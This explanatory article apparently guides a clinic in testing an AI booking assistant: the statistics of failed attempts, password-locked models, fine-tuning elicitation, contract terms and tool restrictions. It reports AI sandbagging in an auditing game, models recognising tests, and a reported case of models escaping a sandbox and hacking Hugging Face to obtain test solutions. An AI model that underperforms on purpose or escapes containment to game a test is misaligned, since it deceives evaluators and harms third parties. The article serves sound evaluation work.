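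A tester worried about determined intruders needs many more attempts. After 299 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be just under 1 percent, which would give an intruder who made 100 attempts about a 63 percent chance of getting in. To be 95 percent confident that 100 attempts give the intruder less than a 10 percent chance, the tester needs 2,844 failures in a row, about 28 times as many attempts as the intruder makes.

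### Attempts that resemble one another

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Test writers often produce hundreds of prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that fails one version of a request will probably fail the next. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics to estimate how many independent prompts such a set is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

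Here *m* is the number of prompts per template, and *ρ* measures how closely results from the same template agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (completely). With 300 prompts from 12 templates, *m* is 25. If *ρ* is 0.1, the set is equivalent to about 88 independent prompts, and the highest plausible success rate is closer to 3 percent than to 1 percent. If *ρ* is 1, the set is equivalent to only 12. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the similarities for an exact limit.

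Kaur counts a hundred prompts by one expert as a single attempt if each prompt is based on the previous answer. A second attempt would require someone, preferably a different person, to start again from scratch.

Testers also need to say what they are counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an old model. According to the card, 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would get one.

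### What the failures don't cover

Even 299 independent failures are evidence only about the prompts, tools and budget used in the test. A March 2026 study shows how narrow that evidence can be.

*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on ten everyday situations, such as a quarrel or a tight deadline. Each model wrote a short story and gave practical advice about every situation five times, producing 300 replies in total. None of them solved the problem through a miracle, a supernatural force or an unexplained coincidence. By the formula above, such solutions should appear in fewer than 1 percent of replies. But when Shigemura asked the same models directly for examples of such solutions, they gave them in 75 of 90 trials, with rates from 80 to 87 percent depending on the model.

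Shigemura concludes that the models suppress what they have learned. The evidence for this is weak, because the prompts didn't call for miracles, and listing examples of miracles is a different task from putting one in a story. Shigemura also labeled all the replies alone and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions. The study does show that an ability can be missing from hundreds of replies and still appear when someone asks for it. If the clinic reads 300 old conversations and finds no medical advice, it learns that the assistant rarely volunteers such advice, but not whether the model can give it.

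Kaur points out that failures on one kind of input put no limit on the success rate for another kind, unless the tester has reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions from users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks, because the sample of real questions contained mostly ordinary use.

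To judge a failure, the tester also needs to know how often the same method succeeds with models that have the ability. Scientists call a test on such a model a positive control. Suppose a method finds the ability in 90 percent of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of those that don't. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or one ninth. A tester who had put the probability at 50 percent would lower it to 10 percent. If the method found the ability in only 5 percent of the models that have it and never gave a false alarm, the tester would lower the probability only to 49 percent.

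One failure of a good method can therefore be stronger evidence than thousands of failed prompts from a fixed list. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 failed prompts to match that first method when the question is whether a model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their methods succeed on these models.

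### Password-locked models

One way to get a positive control is to hide an ability in a model on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They knew how well each model did with the password, so they could measure how much of that performance an elicitation method recovered without it.

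The researchers tried two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are problems with good answers. In reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round.

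The locked models were small open-weight ones from 2023 and 2024. The table shows what each kind of training recovered in the four main tasks.

| Task | Problems | Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | One demonstration often recovered most of the ability | Recovered most of it |
| Competition math | 12,500 | One demonstration often recovered most of the ability | Did worse, because the model began with very few correct answers |
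| Explaining an error in code | 3,726 | Improved quickly, but stopped well short of the score with the password | Recovered most of it |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 15,439 | Needed a few hundred demonstrations | Not reported |

Prompting recovered almost nothing. Worked examples and simple jailbreaks didn't help, and guessing the password helped only when the guess was very close. This is weak evidence about prompting in general, because the researchers had locked the models with a password that nobody was likely to guess, and they describe the models as a poor test of prompting methods.

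Fine-tuning also recovered abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. For example, demonstrations from one area of math restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. Demonstrations from a field where the researchers hadn't locked the model were much less effective.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weak early model, they did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own performance with the password, however many answers they trained on. This is a problem when testing for any ability at which a model may be better than the people who write the demonstrations.

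Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model produced random text, because the model never gave a good answer for training to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found a similar difference in a newer model, where supervised fine-tuning recovered a planted ability within about 100 training steps but reinforcement learning did not.

Abilities hidden in real models may be harder to recover than planted ones. Greenblatt and colleagues ran a small experiment with artificial functions, in which models locked during their original training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the ability as models locked afterwards. The researchers had also trained most of their models to perform well on each task before locking them, so the ability may have been unusually easy to reach.

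### An audit of five models

Models can fail a test by accident, but they can also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) and *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) both report that models often suspect they are being tested.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could spot a model hiding an ability. One team prepared five models, two of which scored lower than they could on some tests. A second team, the auditors, had to identify these two models and the affected tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, expert science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. For comparison, the auditors had a small model they knew to be honest.

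In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal states. They classified one of the five models correctly and flagged all three honest models. They missed Cedar, which was underperforming on most of the tests, and named it the only model fit to deploy.

Prompts misled the auditors most, because many of them raised the scores of honest models as much as those of the two models that were hiding abilities. Even random, unrelated text sometimes raised scores. The auditors put a 95 percent chance on one honest model sandbagging, though it was a copy of their own comparison model made to look larger. The probes gave the right signal for Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on it.

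In the second phase, the testers had another 80 hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its scores so much that they identified it as sandbagging. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. They never trained the other sandbagging model, Oak, on the hacking exercises, the only test on which it underperformed. When the researchers trained Oak on those exercises after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

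That figure overstates how much Oak had been hiding, because unlocking the model raised its score by only 13 points. Honest models sometimes improved too, one of them by 10 points on the science questions. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. A buyer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why its score rose. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove underperformance, whether or not they can detect it.

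Fine-tuning on one task did not always raise scores on others. It did for Cedar, but training Oak on reasoning or programming did not raise its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help either, although *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, had recovered hidden abilities that way. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test questions. Both their study and *The Elicitation Game* found that fine-tuning on a few demonstrations works well.

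The main game had one team of auditors and five models, too few to show how often such an audit would fail. Taylor and colleagues also warn that planted abilities may be easier to recover than those a model hides for reasons of its own. Still, the auditors had weeks to work and full access to the models' weights, yet they did worse than guessing when they relied on reading answers and trying prompts, the only two methods available to a buyer with a chat window.

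### From a failed test to a claim about use

The clinic wants to know what will happen when patients, staff and possibly criminals use the assistant, but a test can only show what happened when the testers used it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what must be true for test results to support a claim about later use. Redwood is the AI safety organization where Greenblatt and Roger worked on password-locked models.

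Suppose the testers fail to get a break-in out of the assistant, and the clinic concludes that nobody who uses it will get one either. The argument needs four premises:

1. The test task is similar to the real one or easier, so a model that could do the real one would do well on the test.
2. The testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for.
3. The model performs about as well in the test as it ever will in use.
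4. The product, and the methods people use on it, stay the same after the test.

A model that fails a test task may still succeed at the real one if the two tasks differ. For example, a practice website may lack the flaw that makes the clinic's own site easy to break into. Testers can guard against this by including easier parts of the real task, such as finding a known flaw when told which page contains it.

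Judging whether the testers are capable enough mostly means comparing their skills and working hours with those of the people they stand in for. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors can stand in for terrorists who act alone, because the contractors are more numerous and probably more skilled, but not for everyone in the world who works on AI.

A claim that a model lacks an ability also goes out of date as methods improve. Redwood proposes treating the product as fixed for a limited period and testing it again when better scaffolds or training methods appear. This works only while the model stays on servers that the developer or vendor controls. Once someone has copied the weights, the developer or vendor can't withdraw the model even if a new test reveals a danger.

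The hardest premise to support is that the model performs about as well in the test as it will in use. Redwood examines two ways to argue for it.

The easier way is to prompt a version of the model trained to help with everything. The testers list possible causes of underperformance, such as reluctance to do harm, imitation of how a human would do the task, or sandbagging. They then argue that the general training would have removed most of these. Reluctance to do harm, for example, would have shown up on many training tasks. Finally, they argue that any cause the training could have missed is unlikely to be present.

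This argument fails if the list is incomplete, or if a cause affects so few tasks that the general training missed it. Redwood judged the models of its time incapable of sandbagging on selected tasks. Testers would need new evidence to make the same judgment about a late-2026 model.

The stronger way is to fine-tune the model on the task itself, and this argument has three steps. Whatever lowers the model's performance in the test must also lower it on the training tasks. The training must reward the model for doing better. And the training must actually remove the underperformance. Each of these can fail:

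- With ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, a problem that affects only one of the test tasks never comes up in training.
- People who grade answers may not recognize the best ones, and people who write demonstrations may use methods that don't suit the model. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to work like a human might do worse.
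- Good demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few. If the model underperforms only rarely, it loses so little in training that the training may not correct the problem. Some abilities, such as learning from experience over a month, might also emerge without any training aimed at them, and developers might then have no practical way to train the model to show them.

Redwood regards experiments such as those with password-locked models as the strongest support for the claim that fine-tuning removes underperformance. If fine-tuning recovers many different planted abilities, it will probably recover a naturally hidden one that resembles them. But researchers check the recovery by comparing the fine-tuned model's score with its score when given the password, so they can only check abilities they already knew how to bring out. They have no comparison score for an ability that no one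 has ever got a model to show.

Redwood concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question. This is more useful to a buyer than the view that evaluations can never set an upper limit on ability, because the buyer can use it to decide what to ask. A vendor who says that experts couldn't get the assistant to attack a website should be able to say who the experts were, what access they had, and whether the same methods worked on a model known to have the ability.

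### Ruling out an ability without relying on failures

A model's design sometimes shows that it lacks an ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose architecture and training data show that it can't process audio. This is stronger evidence than any number of failed attempts. By the same reasoning, if the clinic's model accepts only text, it can't process a patient's voicemail. This conclusion applies only to the model, so the assistant will be able to answer voicemails if the vendor adds a program that turns speech into text.

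Most of the abilities that worry a buyer don't depend on the type of input, so the model's design won't rule them out. Evaluators can instead divide an ability into parts, work out which parts depend on others, and test them separately. A model that can't do one necessary part can't do the whole. Parts are often shorter and easier to check than the full task, so a failure is less likely to come from a small testing budget. But evaluators still have to show that the model lacks the part and that it can't complete the task another way. For example, a model that can't guess a password may still get into the booking website through a flaw in the login page.

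### The strongest negative conclusion from each kind of evidence

The conclusions in this table apply only to the version of the model that the testers used.

| Evidence | Strongest negative conclusion | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of the ability in 300 ordinary conversations | The assistant shows it unasked in fewer than 1% of such conversations | It shows the ability whenever someone asks |
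| 5 failed requests | With requests like these, it succeeds less than 45% of the time | It often succeeds, even without better prompts |
| 299 independent failed attempts | With these prompts, tools and budget, it succeeds less than 1% of the time | It succeeds with a different setup, or for someone who tries hundreds of times |
| Failure of skilled testers whose methods work on models known to have the ability | People with no more skill, access or money than the testers probably can't get it to do this | Better-equipped people succeed, or someone finds a new method |
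| Failure after fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the same task | The model probably has no hidden ability that a little training would bring out | More training or new tools add the ability, or the model's own best method differs from the demonstrations |
| Failure at a part that every known method requires | The model can't do the task by any known method | Someone finds a method that avoids that part |
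| A design that excludes the ability | The model can't do it | The vendor adds a tool that can |

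## How can a buyer test with limited access and money?

Fine-tuning a model on a task, or hiring testers whose methods have worked on other models, gives far better evidence than a list of failed prompts, but most clinics can do neither. A clinic can still learn a lot for less than $1,000 in computing if it tests the model as well as the product and chooses carefully which abilities to look for.

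### What a buyer can reach

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that outside evaluators get into three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send the model requests and read its replies, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model and see some of its internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next token. White-box access lets them inspect and change all of the internals.

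What evaluators can learn also depends on what the developer tells them and how long they have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information (examples) | Time |
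|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a version that doesn't refuse and the option to switch filters off | System prompt, tools, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning and token probabilities | AL1 plus a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | AL2 plus all the internals | AL2 plus the developer's full test reports | More than 20 business days |

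An ordinary customer has less access than AL1. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on the commercial model can hide its abilities, and that rate limits (caps on how many requests an account can send) may leave testers with too few answers. But they were writing about dangerous abilities in unreleased models. A clinic doesn't need a version without refusals to find out whether a model can summarize a referral letter. The clinic can also spread its test over months, because the model is already on sale.

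| What the buyer can reach | What it can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product | What the assistant answers, refuses and does unasked | Whether a failure comes from the model or the product |
| The same model through the developer's API | What the model can do with good instructions, tools and many attempts | Abilities behind the developer's safeguards, and the effect of any fine-tuning by the vendor |
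| The weights | What fine-tuning brings out, including abilities behind trained refusals | How the developer trained the model, and how the vendor set up the product |

Buyers can get the weights only if the vendor uses an open-weight model. A clinic with the weights could have deeper access to its model than professional evaluators get to closed models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The clinic would still need an engineer and rented hardware.

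Some APIs also report token probabilities, which can save money. If the right answer to a question is a single word, one request may show that the model gives that word a 3 percent probability. Estimating that probability by repeating the question would take hundreds of requests. This method doesn't work for long answers or for models that reason before they reply.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Identify the exact model and version. The vendor can look up the identifier that its software sends to the developer, the reasoning-effort setting, and whether anyone has fine-tuned the model. Asking the assistant is unreliable, because models often misidentify themselves.
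2. Collect the developer's system card, which is its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, along with any outside evaluations and any documents the law requires.
3. List the ability areas that would matter in this setting.
4. Test the product as sold, using invented patients, a copy of the calendar and phone numbers that belong to the clinic.
5. Test the underlying model through the API, with clear instructions, worked examples and tools.
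6. Spend large budgets only on the few areas where a success would change a decision.

The first step can be hard because one product name may cover several models. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 5.5*, the company ran its benchmarks with safeguards on. When these intervened, the older Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the biology tasks. In a separate test, the software company Zapier used no substitute models and counted every intervention as a failure, which lowered the score. A buyer needs to know which of these methods produced a published figure, and whether its own vendor's product switches models the same way.

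System cards are most useful as evidence of what a model can do. If the card lists writing working programs as an ability, the clinic can skip that test and check only whether the product allows it. The model may also have abilities that the card doesn't mention. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI tests by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, criticizes recent cards from the largest developers for giving little information about why they include some benchmarks, or whether the developer ran others and left them out. Charnock and colleagues add that some developers report only results with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them.

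A buyer can test a product without expert graders. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested ten models as agents in four public-service scenarios and used fixed rules to classify what they did. The main problems were skipped work and documents that contradicted the records. The agents rarely probed the limits of what they were allowed to do. One institution, whose compliance rules in practice limited it to European models, used the results to choose Mistral-Small-2603. That model probed its limits least often, about once in 50 open-ended runs, and took no invalid actions. It also wrote few files, so part of its clean record may come from doing less. The test helps a buyer see how models tend to behave when left to work, but it doesn't show the most they can do.

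The sixth step saves the most money. The clinic has no reason to test for an ability if it would make the same choice either way. For example, the clinic should withhold the doctors' notes in any case, so it doesn't need to pay to find out what the model could do with them.

### Choosing the ability areas

To choose the areas, the clinic can ask who will use the assistant, what data it can see and what harm could plausibly follow. Its users are patients, front-desk staff and possibly an intruder. The assistant sees names, phone numbers, appointment times and which doctor each patient is seeing. A reasonable list might be:

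| Ability area | Main users | Plausible harm | What a bad result could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising on symptoms and medicines | Patients | A patient relies on a wrong answer and delays care | How the assistant handles medical questions |
| Ranking callers by urgency | Staff | A seriously ill patient waits | Whether staff may use it this way |
| Summarizing referral letters | Staff | The summary leaves out an allergy | Whether staff may paste in letters |
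| Translating instructions | Patients, staff | A patient eats before a fasting test | Whether a person must check translations |
| Inferring illnesses from bookings | Staff, intruders | Someone learns a patient's diagnosis | Whether the assistant can see past appointments |
| Writing convincing messages in the clinic's name | Intruders | Patients pay a false bill | Whether texts must follow a fixed template |
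| Writing programs that process patient data in bulk | Staff, intruders | Someone copies the whole patient list | How many records the assistant can read at once |

A strong model of late 2026 will manage most of these within a few attempts. One reproduced success is enough to act on in the areas that involve intruders. For work that staff would hand over to the model, the clinic needs to know how often the model gets it wrong. If 4 of 100 summaries leave out something important, the true rate of such omissions is probably between 2 and 10 percent.

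Risk depends on more than the ability itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, recommends that a test of a dangerous ability specify the harm, who might cause it and what that person already has. The test should then identify which obstacle the model removes, how that changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise needed, and which obstacles remain. It should also consider whether the same ability helps defenders.

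In the false bills example, an intruder who has broken into the assistant already has the patients' phone numbers and a way to text them, but lacks the time to write 2,000 messages that each mention the right doctor and date. The model can write them in minutes. Patients still have to believe the message and pay, and fewer will if the clinic never asks for payment by text and tells them so. The test should therefore measure whether the model can write many accurate, personal messages, since one eloquent message is much weaker evidence of this danger.

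A ready-made list of abilities would save work, and one published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre looks suitable. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 cognitive abilities, including planning, navigation and social interaction, and identifies four as most relevant: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualization, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. It is an external study, and its proposals are not the Commission's position.

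The list isn't much use for choosing what to test. Burden and colleagues designed it to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose under EU law, so it contains abstract abilities and no harms. Ranking callers by urgency takes both comprehension and reasoning, but a model could score high on both and still fail to recognize a heart attack. The scoring is also a poor fit, because a model's level on each ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, while a clinic worried about intruders may care about a success rate of 1 percent.

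When Burden and colleagues measure one ability, they discard tasks that demand more of another. A buyer can use the same rule when writing test tasks. A badly photographed referral letter tests vision as well as summarizing, so the clinic should test summaries on clean text first.

### The clinic's test plan and its cost

The clinic tests each of the seven areas at three levels of effort, with 100 attempts at each level. That makes 7 × 3 × 100 = 2,100 runs. The tokens per run in this table are assumptions:

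| Level of effort | Runs | Tokens per run | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product as sold | 700 | 5,000 | 3.5 million |
| Model with clear instructions and worked examples | 700 | 25,000 | 17.5 million |
| Model with tools and a scaffold | 700 | 120,000 | 84 million |
| All | 2,100 | 50,000 (average) | 105 million |

At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the plan costs $525. That price is realistic for a strong model, but the actual price depends on the kind of token. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million input tokens stored from an earlier request. The average is $5 if one token in 16 is output and none of the input is stored.

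If half the tokens were output, as could happen with a model that reasons at length, the price would average $12 and the plan would cost $1,260. Anthropic bills reasoning tokens for the previous Opus model as output (Adi, 2026, *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*). Runs with tools can be much cheaper, because the software resends the whole conversation at every step and most of it can come from storage. With 80 percent stored input, 10 percent new input and 10 percent output, the average falls to $2.56 and the plan costs about $270. A small model of the kind a vendor might choose for bookings would probably cost even less.

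The clinic then adds ten long runs of 5 million tokens each to test how well the model can infer illnesses from bookings. It chooses this ability because the decision about it is hard. Hiding past appointments would protect patients but stop the assistant from booking follow-up visits. In each run, the model gets an invented year-long calendar and a Python interpreter, and has to work out which patients have a particular condition. At $5 per million tokens, the long runs add $250, for a total of $775.

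Staff time costs more than computing. If the clinic writes 25 tasks per area at ten minutes each, and someone spends two minutes grading each of the 2,100 answers, the work takes about 99 hours, or nearly $4,000 at $40 an hour. Programs can grade some answers, such as rankings with a known correct order, and another model can grade summaries if a doctor checks a sample.

Starting with ten attempts per level cuts the work further, to 210 runs and seven hours of grading. Ten attempts will almost always reveal an ability that works at least a quarter of the time. The clinic then needs to continue to 100 attempts only where the first ten all fail or where it needs an error rate.

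If all 100 attempts fail, the clinic can say with 95 percent confidence that the model succeeds less than 3 percent of the time on such tasks, at that level of effort. If those attempts are 25 tasks tried four times each, they aren't independent, and the upper limit is higher, perhaps 7 percent. Ten failed long runs rule out only success rates above 26 percent.

The number of tests matters too. If the model's true success rate were 3 percent in all 21 combinations of area and effort, the chance that at least one combination would produce 100 straight failures would be about 64 percent. A clinic that wants to be 95 percent confident about all 21 at once should therefore claim only that each success rate is at most 6 percent, even if the attempts are independent.

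### What to leave to the developer or a specialist

The clinic's list leaves out biological weapons and breaking into computer systems. Developers and government institutes test for both, and the clinic's own tests would probably be misleading. If it asked Opus 5.5 for help with an attack, the response might reflect a filter or an older model instead of what Opus 5.5 can do.

Judging the answers also takes expertise, and in biology even an expert can't do it by reading alone. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work.

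Hacking tests can also cause harm. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the test's solutions. A clinic can't be expected to contain a model better than OpenAI did.

The clinic also has less reason to run these tests. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can use the same model elsewhere, so buying an appointment assistant adds very little to that danger. But the clinic gives the model access to a calendar, a texting tool and patients who trust the clinic's name, and nobody else is likely to test what the model can do with those. If the clinic worries about its booking website, it can hire a security tester who has AI tools and written permission from the companies that run the site.

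### Registering the plan in advance

A clinic that has already chosen an assistant has a reason to want clean results. With 21 sets of results, it could easily leave out an embarrassing one. Pre-registration, a practice from medicine and psychology, makes this harder. Before collecting any data, the testers write down what they will do and how they will analyze the results, then store a time-stamped copy.

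Carro and colleagues build pre-registration into a protocol meant especially for small and medium-sized teams. The protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The team registers its plan, privately if it prefers, at the end of the third phase. It finishes with a report that explains every departure from the plan.

A two-page plan would be enough for the clinic. It should give the model version and settings, the areas and tasks, the number of attempts, what counts as a success, who grades the answers, when testing may stop early and what the clinic will do about each result. For example, if any of the ten long runs identifies the right patients, the assistant loses access to past appointments. Deciding this in advance keeps the clinic from dismissing a success later. The clinic can email the plan to its lawyer to have a dated copy, but it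 shouldn't send the tasks to the vendor, who could adjust the product to pass them.

Carro and colleagues defend pre-registration against the common objections that it takes too much work at the start and prevents exploration. They argue that planning is less trouble than discovering afterwards that the data can't answer the question, and that testers may depart from the plan if they explain why. They accept that the protocol doesn't suit very short deadlines or purely exploratory work. A clinic receptionist can spend an hour trying odd questions without a plan, but the clinic should report those findings separately from the planned results.

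A buyer who copied the registered plan in Carro and colleagues' customer service example would learn nothing about the model's other abilities. The example applies the protocol to a 2024 study of an agent that answers questions for an online physics competition, and all the measures concern that job, such as the accuracy of the agent's answers and the amount of text it uses. In the suggested timeline, preparing the test data takes 7 of 22 weeks.

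### Contract terms that permit testing

Hundreds of strange requests can look like an attack, so the vendor or developer may suspend the clinic's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even specialist evaluators get access to leading models only at the developer's discretion. The clinic should ask its vendor for written permission to run the tests and a promise not to suspend its account over them. The contract should also provide a test copy with the same settings as the live product, and let the clinic keep its results and share them with other buyers.

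The vendor can't give permission on the developer's behalf. National Law Review says a contract should state who is responsible when an upstream model provider's terms conflict with what the customer needs. The clinic can ask the vendor to confirm that the developer allows the planned tests, or it can open its own account with the developer and follow the developer's rules.

The US government has recently obtained stronger testing rights. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, adopted an AI contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026, as Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency issued the clause before formal rulemaking. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that the clause combines notice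 of a model change, access to the new model, and tests run by the buyer. An early draft, described by tianpan.co (2026), gave buyers access to both the old and new models for 30 days after a major change and 15 days after a minor one. A clinic could use the 15 days to repeat its first round of 210 runs.

Even the government's June draft did not require contractors to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also let the government test models against its own benchmarks, which it could keep secret unless it took action against the contractor, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). BSA, a software industry group, objected and asked for widely available test methods instead. The objection is reasonable because vendors can't correct or dispute a failure they can't see,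 but they can also tune a product to pass a published test. A clinic can avoid both problems by telling the vendor which areas and methods it will use, keeping the tasks private, and showing the vendor any task that leads to a complaint.

Zava recommends the clause as a model for private contracts but doesn't assume that other buyers have the GSA's bargaining power. A clinic that pays a monthly subscription may be unable to change the contract at all. For products bought off the shelf, Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests comparing the vendor's standard terms with the buyer's requirements. If the terms forbid testing, the clinic can count that against the product. Some buyers never make this comparison, because AI features can arrive without any review. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes how this happens in public bodies through low-cost purchases, subscriptions and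 donations.

### Pooled testing

A clinic with four employees doesn't have 99 spare hours or anyone who can connect a model to a Python interpreter, so not every clinic can be expected to run the full plan. But hundreds of clinics may use the same assistant, and most of the work needs to be done only once for all of them.

If 50 clinics shared the plan, the $775 of computing and nearly $4,000 of staff time would come to about $95 each. If each clinic also tested the same ability 60 times, they would have 3,000 attempts between them. If those attempts were independent and all failed, the highest plausible success rate would fall from 3 percent to 0.1 percent. Sharing works only if every clinic has the same model version and settings.

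Public bodies already share contracts and reviews when they buy AI. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports that more than four in five state AI contracts in one dataset came through a single cooperative program, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José launched in 2023, has more than 3,000 members from 900 agencies, and vendors may not sit on its procurement committee. San José also has vendors of high-risk systems fill in a standard fact sheet on training data, performance and updates. There seems to be no established program in which small buyers share capability tests, but a professional association or a regional health authority could start one.

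Sharing can also spread mistakes. Kim and Kesari warn that gaps in a cooperative contract pass to everyone who adopts it. Of the 3,771 provisions they examined in state AI contracts, only 5.3 percent dealt with transparency, including audit rights. A shared test could have the same problem if, say, nobody thought to include translation. The clinics should publish the list of areas tested along with the results, so that members can see what was left out. They also shouldn't let the vendor pay for the test.

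A pooled test can cover the underlying model and the vendor's standard product, but not the access each clinic has granted. One clinic may have connected the assistant to a calendar that shows only free slots, while another may have used a calendar where receptionists type the reason for each visit. Each clinic therefore still has to check its own copy, which takes an afternoon, an invented patient and a spare phone.

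## Which harms can tool restrictions prevent?

Tests will probably show that the clinic's model can do most of what the clinic worries about. The clinic can't remove those abilities, but it can decide what to connect the model to. An ability does damage only through a channel, meaning a route from the model's output to the outside world. A model that can write 2,000 convincing false bills harms nobody until someone or something sends them. The assistant's channels are the bookings it writes, the texts it sends and the replies patients read in the chat window.

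The usual way to narrow such channels is least privilege, which means granting only the access the job needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule at five levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which values the model may put into a call, how much data comes back, and how much authority the model can pass on to another agent. A vendor who says "it has only three tools" has described only the first level. The product still fails at the fourth level if its calendar tool returns every patient's name, doctor and reason for visiting.

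### The controls, from strongest to weakest

| Control | Example in the clinic | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | The assistant can't browse the web or run programs | The scaffold, which contains no such tool | Anything the model can do by writing text |
| A tool with fixed arguments | It can send a standard reminder, and only to the number on file | The tool's own code | Reminders that nobody needs |
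| Read-only access | It can look up opening hours but not change them | The system that holds the data | Leaks of whatever it reads |
| Credentials limited to the current user | While it talks to one patient, the calendar returns only that patient's bookings | The calendar's server | Someone who poses as the patient |
| Blocked network access | Its software can connect only to the calendar and the texting service | The operating system or a firewall | Data sent through those two services |
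| Human approval | A receptionist confirms cancellations | The scaffold, which waits for an answer | Approvals by people who didn't read the request |
| Rate or token limits | It can send at most 60 texts a day | The texting service or the scaffold | Any harm that stays under the limit |

The order is approximate. For example, having a careful person approve one large payment a month provides better protection than limiting a model to read-only access to a file of diagnoses.

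OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a nonprofit foundation's list of security risks, recommends most of these controls. It names three root causes of damage by AI agents: tools that do more than the job needs, accounts with wider permissions than the job needs, and important actions that nobody has to approve. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in the August 2026 edition of the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

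Leaving a tool out is the strongest control because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* likewise notes that nobody can misuse a credential the agent doesn't hold. But a vendor may wrongly think it has left a tool out. One of OWASP's examples is a plugin that developers tried, replaced with a better one and forgot to disconnect.

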